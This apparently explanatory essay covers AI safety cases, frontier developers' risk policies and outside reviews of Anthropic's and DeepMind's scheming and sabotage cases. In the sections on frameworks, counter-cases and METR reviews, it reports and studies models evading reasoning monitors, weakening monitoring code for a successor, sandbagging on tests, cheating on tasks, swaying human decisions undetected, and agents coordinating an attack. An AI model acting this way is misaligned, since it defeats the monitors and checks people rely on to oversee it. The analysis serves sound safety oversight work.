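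A monitor outage should lead the developer to stop the model rather than start a review. A developer that relied on the average risk over a year could leave the monitor broken for 137 days and still claim to have met its limit of 0.0005. It would be safer to let whoever is on call suspend the model as soon as the monitor goes down, and to require the risk owner's approval to restart it.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

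Anthropic used to have a similar stopping rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm until it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3, which took effect in February 2026.

The newest edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July and attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one careful company paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

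The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding requirements are in the second group. For example, if a model is heavily relied on and has access to sensitive systems, its developer should make a strong argument that it will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. This is close to asking for a safety case. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but doesn't guarantee it, and says it can't commit unconditionally to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It has separate commitments for when it can be confident that its competitors are also following those recommendations.

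Mowshowitz finds little in version 3 that would bind Anthropic. He says the chief executive, the chief science officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, might be able to veto big advances in capability. But he sees no condition that a model must meet before release. Anthropic's risk reports are supposed to explain why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. A board can use such a judgement, but a company that expects enormous benefits from AI could use it to justify a large risk.

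The other new document is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals on which Anthropic grades itself. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports the outcome of one goal. In February 2026, the company gave itself until January 2027 to build an internal method of getting past its chemical and biological weapons filters that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders in its bug bounty programme. It had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding, but finished in October, nearly three months early. Missing the date would not have stopped a release, but a growing list of promised and actual dates is the kind of record a board needs to judge an engineer's claim that a monitor is 70% likely to be ready.

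Anthropic also has thresholds based on what its models can do, and in November 2026 it reached the one for AI-assisted research. The company meets this threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. According to the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not met it. The statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about the company's research as a whole. An advantage of counting expectations is that the company can meet the threshold before the danger arrives.

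Anthropic's own plan for this threshold is mostly a list of tasks, including doing ambitious security research, logging all critical development activity and using AI to search the logs for problems, and publishing risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. Under the much stricter industry-wide recommendation, a developer should argue convincingly that even its most privileged insiders, including the chief executive, could not use its models to do catastrophic harm.

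On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company would delay the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, says that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* says that the company wants to improve the security of the model's files and the quality of its alignment. Anthropic has also begun a voluntary 14-day waiting period before it uses a significantly more capable model to help improve later ones.

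This is a real drawback, since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But neither report gives a measure of what would satisfy Anthropic in January, so an outsider could not tell whether the company had kept to its condition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, describes halting AI development as "infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The essay's opening doesn't specify what evidence would change his mind.

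### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European Union

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before a model with "High" capability is released. For "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own safety leaders, reviews the safeguards and the residual risk and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

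OpenAI has kept its safeguard requirements but may relax them if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the situation had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because of the same competitive pressure.

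OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the EU. It covers risks such as a single incident in which a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. If the residual risk is too high, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model until it has added enough protection. It judges that risk in light of "implemented safeguards", which on a natural reading excludes an unfinished monitor.

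The document sets no maximum probability of harm, so nobody could use it to calculate a break-even chance like 37.5%. OpenAI instead compares models with descriptions of capabilities, one of which overlaps with a what-if case. At the second of three loss-of-control tiers, a model can reliably evade several kinds of detection, including monitors that read its reasoning. A developer whose model reached this tier would have learned that one of its mitigations might no longer work. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

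OpenAI also writes down why it considers a risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. In the invented example, one such condition would be that the monitor is not running, and the what-if case would already give the resulting risk. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI updates its report when it has reasonable grounds to think the justification has been seriously undermined, for example by further training or a serious incident. For its most capable models, it also considers an update every six months, but may skip it if it expects to release a more capable model within a month.

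These requirements follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. A signatory must define its criteria for accepting risk and go ahead only if the risks meet them. If they don't, it must take appropriate measures, such as restricting the model or withdrawing it from the market.

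The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for people getting round mitigations or switching them off. A developer that assumed a perfect monitor would have trouble meeting it. It could comply by calculating the risk without the monitor and showing that it remains tolerable, or by making the monitor a condition of use. Developers still choose their own criteria, but they have to send their reasoning to the Commission's AI Office.

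The third version of Google DeepMind's framework, published in September 2025, keeps the review of safety cases before general release and extends it to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The extension covers some internal use before release, when a model can already do damage inside the company.

### A limit for every developer

A company that stops alone falls behind its rivals, so both Anthropic and OpenAI now ask for common rules. On the day Anthropic announced its delay, its chief executive proposed legislation that would let authorities block the release of dangerous models. OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours later, according to InfoCom, which cites TechCrunch.

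In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They worry that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if people could no longer understand it. Developers would agree on a series of thresholds and pass each one only after showing they had sufficient safeguards. A News, a Turkish news site, reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Altman and Brockman's rule has the same form as the one for the invented monitor, but it would apply to every leading developer.

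OpenAI wants to measure progress towards the thresholds partly by *perplexity*, a score that is lower when a model is better at predicting the next piece of a text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reports that the logarithm of this score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as someone choosing between 2.7 equally likely continuations, compared with 2.1 for the newer model.

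Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at scores between about 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He argues that this uncertainty is a reason to set limits on the score itself, because a test for a particular ability can't detect one that nobody has thought of. He wants developers to agree not to pass a limit until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitors of written reasoning.

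He also admits several weaknesses in the measure. Developers train and test on different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Reasoning step by step before answering makes a model far more capable but doesn't improve its perplexity, so a developer could stay within the limit while its system became more dangerous. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and near it a small improvement in score may bring a large jump in ability. OpenAI calculated its published scores on its own internal code, which outsiders can't check. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers also have doubts, pointing out that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

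The proposal lacks most of what it would need to work as a rule. Pachocki names neither a first limit nor a date. Altman and Brockman leave open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. They also need to define sufficient monitoring, as the invented board did by setting a pass mark. Until developers agree on a definition, each could claim to have met the condition by its own standard.

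### Can a company make a strong enough case in time?

Some people who work on AI safety think all these rules will fail at the same point. They expect companies won't be able to make a *high-assurance* safety case, meaning a thorough, checkable argument that the risk of an existential catastrophe is very low. They are most doubtful about AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything, if it arrives within about four years.

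Security is one reason. The developer's filters and monitors would not cover a stolen copy, so the developer would have to keep out the best-funded state hackers. That would be very difficult in four years without severely slowing its own work.

Ruling out scheming may be just as hard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company will accept a 0.2% risk of catastrophe, and that favourable tests have lowered its estimate of the chance that the model is scheming to 4%. If it treats an unstopped scheme as a catastrophe, it still needs to show that its other safeguards would stop at least 19 schemes out of 20, even though the model may be better than its staff at finding gaps in them. The 4% also depends heavily on how likely scheming seemed before testing, and competent people disagree about that. The company may therefore be unable to prove that its model is safe, even if it is right to think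 that the model probably is.

A company that couldn't make a safety case would have to pause, perhaps for years, and the sceptics doubt any company would pause alone. Some don't think a relatively careful company should, because it would lose the chance to use its models to reduce the risks that others create. Anthropic gave almost the same reason for dropping its pledge.

One reply is that earlier AI systems could do much of the missing safety work. If they made researchers ten times as productive, a year of research might achieve what would otherwise take a decade. The sceptics answer that such systems would probably arrive less than a year before the ones that need the safety case, and that the company would first have to show that the earlier systems had not sabotaged the research.

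The events of 2026 are a better reply to the sceptics, who assume that companies have little interest in slowing down together. By November, the heads of two leading developers were publicly asking for common limits, and both companies had delayed training to their own disadvantage. But those delays lasted weeks, and a shared limit with no specific number and nobody to enforce it would not keep companies waiting for years.

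Companies could also try to show that the risk is below 5% rather than below 0.2%. This would be easier, though it would probably still require very strong security. But a company might go ahead even if it failed to show this. The sceptics therefore prefer ordinary risk analysis and tests that could produce clear evidence of danger. Risk analysis helps a company choose between safeguards even when it has already decided to continue.

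What-if cases are useful for both purposes. A board that intends to release the invented model regardless can learn that finishing the monitor would cut the risk to a fifth. If it releases the model without the monitor, people outside the company who can see both the risk estimate of 0.001 and the limit of 0.0005 will have evidence that the board broke its own rule.

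## Reviewing the case from outside

Outsiders can hold the invented board to its limit of 0.0005 only if they can trust the figures they compare with that limit. The developer's own staff produced those figures, and most of the staff probably hoped to release the model.

### Arguing for safety

This can distort the result even when everyone is honest. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has long argued that people whose task is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and interpret ambiguous evidence as support, a tendency known as *confirmation bias*. When the invented monitor misses ten of 50 test attacks, an engineer writing the safety case may decide that three of the ten were unrealistic, which lowers the miss rate from 20% to about 15%. If her job were to prove the monitor useless, she might instead ask whether the 40 attacks it caught were too easy.

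Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has a similar worry about AI developers. He thinks writing a safety case puts researchers in the mindset of arguing for safety, and those same researchers may be the first people able to notice that a model is dangerous.

The best-known example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, which the Ministry of Defence and the manufacturer BAE Systems completed in 2005. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in the Nimrod Review of 2009 that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger and prevented the loss. He found that the people involved treated the safety case as paperwork because it was widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe after flying for more than 30 years. BAE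 Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases".

Defenders of safety cases reply that in a sound one, engineers first search for everything that could go wrong and only then argue that they have dealt with each hazard, so the search doesn't presuppose the answer. The chemical and nuclear-waste analyses described earlier work this way, and this is a good reply to the charge that bias is built into the method. But the Nimrod safety case did include a list of hazards. The list covered fire in the part of the aircraft where the fatal fire probably began, but rated that hazard as improbable. Even when the list is complete, the person judging how likely each hazard is may already believe the system is safe.

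An outside reviewer is the usual remedy, and the Nimrod project also had one. The defence company QinetiQ was its independent adviser, but it approved the work without reading BAE Systems' reports.

### Six outsiders and DeepMind's case

Barrett and colleagues reviewed Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the abilities it would need to cause severe harm by scheming. Following Leveson, they deliberately set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy. Six people each worked about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

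Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that they wouldn't influence each other. Many of the problems described in the final paper were already on these lists. The team then examined what the case covered. DeepMind doesn't define "severe harm" in it, and has written elsewhere that society should decide where the threshold lies. Since nobody can test a claim about an undefined harm, the reviewers defined it themselves as a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills more than 100 people or injures thousands.

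The reviewers also had to work out which system DeepMind was calling safe. They drew a diagram with eleven components, including the person who sets the task, the model's memory and tools, the monitors, and the staff who can step in. They judged that DeepMind's tests covered only one of these, the language model.

Next, the team brainstormed its own pathways to harm. In one group, a model that helps write Google's monitoring or testing software weakens it slightly, and a more capable successor later exploits the weakness. Other pathways don't require scheming. An engineer in a hurry might give an AI tool too much access or set up a sandbox with the wrong limits. The reviewers judged that stealth would help in these human-error scenarios but wasn't necessary. They also suggested further study of whether many copies of a model might together do what no single copy could.

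The paper is dated April 2026. By the end of July, Anthropic had disclosed three breaches that began with misconfigured test environments, and OpenAI's agents had divided up the work of attacking Hugging Face. The reviewers were writing about Google without inside information and didn't predict either event, but they had listed both kinds of failure, which were among the most important of the year.

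The reviewers tested DeepMind's premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth by looking for severe harm that had happened without it. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code, sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and lost over $460 million. In both cases, a bad change passed the ordinary checks without anyone hiding anything.

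Knight's loss is less than half of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, so it is the weaker example. DeepMind could also object that both events were accidents, whereas its argument is about deliberate scheming. But a scheming model could make the same kind of change on purpose and let everyone think it was a mistake.

### What the test results support

For each of DeepMind's test results, the reviewers then asked whether the result was more likely if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. They graded how strongly each result supported the claim on a five-point scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

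| Claim | Support in the stealth tests | Support in the situational awareness tests |
|---|---|---|
| The tests reflect the ability they are meant to measure | Moderate | Weak |
| The model did badly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability that would matter in deployment | Weak | Weak |

A deployment decision depends on the last row. The reviewers found two of the five stealth tests informative. In one, the model has to cover its tracks after subverting a task, and in the other, it has to phrase forbidden content so that a monitor misses it. The reviewers count the eleven situational awareness tests as only about three distinct tests, because in nine of them the model has to notice that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file.

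Anyone who counted near-copies as separate tests would be far too confident in DeepMind's claim. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a model without situational awareness fails any given test 95% of the time, and a model with it fails 30% of the time. One failure then favours the claim by about three to one, three independent failures by about 32 to one, and eleven independent failures by more than 300,000 to one.

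Sandbagging weakens the evidence further. If a model with situational awareness would deliberately fail 90% of the time, eleven failures favour the claim by less than two to one, even if they are independent.

Barrett and colleagues published no such numbers for the real tests, because they thought the inputs were too subjective and the results too closely related. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence valued the exercise because it made them look at that evidence from different angles, but they didn't find its outputs directly useful.

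The team also went through the argument step by step and listed 20 defeaters. DeepMind had already raised half of them. It acknowledged, for instance, that to save money, a company might oversee AI agents less closely than people. DeepMind still expected the case to hold in the near future, so the reviewers assumed that it had accepted the risk from these doubts. They found no estimate of that risk and no explanation of why it was acceptable. In their view, a developer can't accept a residual risk until it has resolved or assessed every defeater.

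### Three counter-cases

Barrett and colleagues developed their strongest objections into three counter-cases. The first concerns DeepMind's use of test results. It has six parts, and the reviewers consider any one of them enough on its own if it is strong. For example, DeepMind lists sandbagging as a limitation but gives no reason to rule it out. The tests also record only what the model did, so they can't distinguish a model that doesn't understand its situation from one that does but chose not to act on it.

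The broadest objection in this counter-case is to testing in general. Engineers whose systems could do severe harm typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion trials without a failure. This objection would defeat almost any AI safety case that relied mainly on tests, so DeepMind can learn less from it about what to fix than from the other objections.

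The second counter-case concerns the human oversight that DeepMind's argument assumes. DeepMind doesn't specify who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene or who can shut it down. An AI system works faster than its reviewers, can produce more than they can read, and may run as many copies with the same flaws. People also get tired of alerts and come to trust a system that is usually right. In one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed human decisions between 35% and 56% of the time without detection. If AI systems also help to write the monitors, a flaw in the model can spread to its own oversight.

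The third counter-case is that testing the product is not enough. Regulators in aviation and medicine also want evidence about how an organisation works. A developer may change its model after testing it, or unknowingly use faulty test software. Its managers may weaken oversight under commercial pressure, and its staff may lack the training to catch a mistake or the freedom to report one. Anthropic had an organisational failure of this sort when contractor traffic ran without classifiers for months.

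The reviewers claim only that DeepMind has not justified its conclusion in the strong form it chose. Their review does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause severe harm. They did not estimate the residual risk, so readers can't tell from the review how far that risk might be from acceptable.

The review has other limits. The reviewers did not know whether DeepMind had used the case to decide whether to deploy the model or had published it as research. The model's official summary cites the case, but DeepMind's safety framework describes the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers applied the standard for a deployment decision. If DeepMind meant the case as research, it never intended to supply some of what they found missing. They also saw only public documents, so a risk assessment they found missing may exist inside the company.

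One of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, helped invent Assurance 2.0, the method the team applied. Several of the findings are that DeepMind didn't follow conventions associated with that method. For example, DeepMind's argument needs only one of two claims to hold, a structure discouraged in the guidance the team used. This criticism is weaker than the finding about overlapping tests, which would count against the case under any method.

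Time is also a practical problem. DeepMind expected its conclusion to cover immediate successors of the model for about four months, and one round of review took three months. With closer contact, the reviewers could have sent the case back as soon as they saw that basic documents were missing, instead of spending weeks reconstructing them.

### What METR could see

METR has had much better access to Anthropic's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a process that began in August 2025. METR read the unredacted report and a draft review by Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team. It also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, for example, that training had not pushed the model to make its written reasoning look innocent.

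Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Barrett and colleagues could not have discovered this because the evidence was in Anthropic's training records, and Anthropic itself had apparently missed it until METR asked. METR wanted to check the other answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. It completed only one interview before publishing, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

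The table compares METR's first three reviews of Anthropic's reports.

| What METR reviewed | Evidence beyond the public report | Main disagreement | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report on Opus 4 (October 2025) | Unredacted text, internal review, checklist answers, one staff interview | The model might conceal bad motives without ever writing them down | Agreed that the risk was low |
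| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | Unredacted text, internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | The model might recognise tests, and little evidence showed the limits of its abilities | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible |
| Automated research section on Opus 4.6 (May 2026) | Internal review, survey questions, some results of internal monitoring | A staff survey could not rule out the danger | Agreed that the risk was very low, but relied on evidence from outside the report |

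The second review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), contains the most detailed criticism. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests, and the review marks METR's agreement with that claim as "uncertain". METR had caught the model cheating in 19 runs of its own tasks, compared with five for the previous model, although it had not tested or checked the two in quite the same way. METR reasoned that if Anthropic's assessment had missed milder misbehaviour, it might have missed something worse.

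METR also recommended that Anthropic extend its monitoring of Claude Code, a programming tool, from 10% to nearly all of its use. The share of use that is monitored can affect a risk estimate more than the monitor's accuracy does. If the hypothetical monitor caught 80% of the attacks it read but read only 10% of the traffic, it would catch 8% of all attacks.

The third review shows how weak evidence can support a reassuring word. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy for its models, so the company relied mainly on a survey asking 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The survey would have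 produced the same result if all 16 had put the chance at 40%.

Five of the 16 participants first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of them had never directly answered the question. METR found no sign of strong pressure in these conversations, but it had only summaries of them. It pointed out that following up only the worrying answers could bias the result. Employees could also see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to rule the danger in or out. Confirmation bias can therefore affect how a company collects its evidence as well as how it argues from that evidence.

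METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had relied only on the evidence in that report. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because there had been no public reports of Opus 4.6 automating a key field of research. A reader who saw only METR's conclusion would not know that it depended on evidence from outside the report.

METR's comments improved the reports. During its review of the pilot report, the number of significant issues fell from six to three and minor ones from 17 to nine. Anthropic's revisions to the Opus 4.6 sabotage report removed two significant issues and six minor ones. METR published both an original and an updated review of each of the two 2026 documents, so readers can see what changed.

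Both reviews also disclose that Anthropic could veto their publication. It didn't use the veto, and its only edit was to have METR reword one minor point that revealed too much about training. METR wants future agreements to let the company remove secrets but not block a review. The veto is a weakness even if Anthropic never uses it, because the public sees only the reviews a company has allowed. Anthropic did let METR disclose that a review was under way, so people would at least have noticed if it was never published.

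Anthropic's internal reviewers have the widest access. In a report on its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic says it shares redacted passages with the Stress-Testing Team, its technical employees more broadly, and some outsiders, and asks the reviewers whether the redactions are appropriate. Internal reviewers can check facts that outsiders must take on trust, but they work for the company whose conclusion they are testing.

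Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an external review of the August 2026 Risk Report but had not done so when the report came out, according to Mowshowitz. METR has since reviewed two sections. In the latest review, which covered the automated research section in November, METR again accepted a low rating with reservations.

Preparing for a reviewer can be useful in itself. Anthropic (2026) found the fourth of its cybersecurity incidents while collecting transcripts to share with METR, and it might not have looked again without the review.

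METR has also tried assessing companies without starting from a company's own safety case. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. A reviewer who writes the assessment is less likely to adopt the developer's choice of pathways, though METR still depended on the companies for access.

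### Attacking the argument or assuming a failure

Counter-cases and what-if cases both consider that the developer may be too optimistic. A counter-case challenges the developer's argument. In the invented example, a reviewer might point out that the engineers who built the monitor also wrote the 50 test attacks, so its 20% miss rate may not apply to real attackers. If she is right, the developer has not justified its figure of 0.0002 harmful events a year, and she doesn't have to supply another figure. A what-if case for the same example assumes that the monitor is missing, keeps the rest of the argument, and calculates a risk of 0.001 harmful events a year.

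A developer can sometimes answer a counter-case with a what-if case. When the reviewer objects to the monitor tests, the developer could reply that the risk is only 0.001 even without a monitor. That would answer the objection if the board could tolerate a risk of 0.001, but in the example its limit is 0.0005.

The reply fails if the counter-case concerns a number used to calculate all the figures. Suppose the reviewer shows that the developer has no good evidence for assuming one serious attempt every ten years, and the true rate is one a year. The risk is then 0.002 with the monitor and 0.01 without it. The risk figure in every what-if case would be too low by a factor of ten, and a long table of these cases might have made the assessment look more thorough than it was. What-if cases therefore can't replace a reviewer who questions the assumptions they share.

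A reviewer can use the what-if cases to decide which evidence to attack first. In the simple version of the example, the reviewer would start with the filter's test results, because losing the filter raises the risk more than losing the monitor. A counter-case can also reveal a missing what-if case. For instance, a developer could use the second counter-case against DeepMind to build a what-if case in which overworked staff approve almost every change the model proposes.

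### A procedure for the reviewer

Suppose that the invented developer submits its safety case with a headline risk of 0.0002 a year. A reviewer could proceed as follows.

1. Ask which decision the case supports and what limit the risk has to meet. Agree in writing that the developer may remove secrets from the review but may not block it.
2. Before looking at the developer's figure, sketch the system, list the pathways to harm and write down a range for the risk. Barrett and colleagues suggest this order to reduce bias, since people tend to stay close to a number they have already seen. Here the reviewer writes 0.0003 to 0.003.
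3. Read the developer's figure and list every mitigation it credits. Mark each one as demonstrated, planned or assumed, and ask where it is running and how much it covers. The headline of 0.0002 is below the reviewer's range because the developer has credited a monitor that it hasn't finished.
4. Ask for the missing what-if cases, first without each credited mitigation and then without anything that several of them share. The risk without the monitor is 0.001. The reviewer also learns that the filter and the monitor use the same small language model, and allowing for that shared weakness raises the risk to 0.00069 with the monitor and 0.00145 without it.
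5. Recalculate the base case. With a 70% chance that the monitor will be ready, the risk is about 0.00092, which is more than four times the headline and almost twice the board's limit of 0.0005.
6. Write the strongest counter-case against the assumptions that remain, such as the rate of serious attempts, and send it to the developer. Publish it with the developer's reply, and list the facts that nobody outside the company could check.
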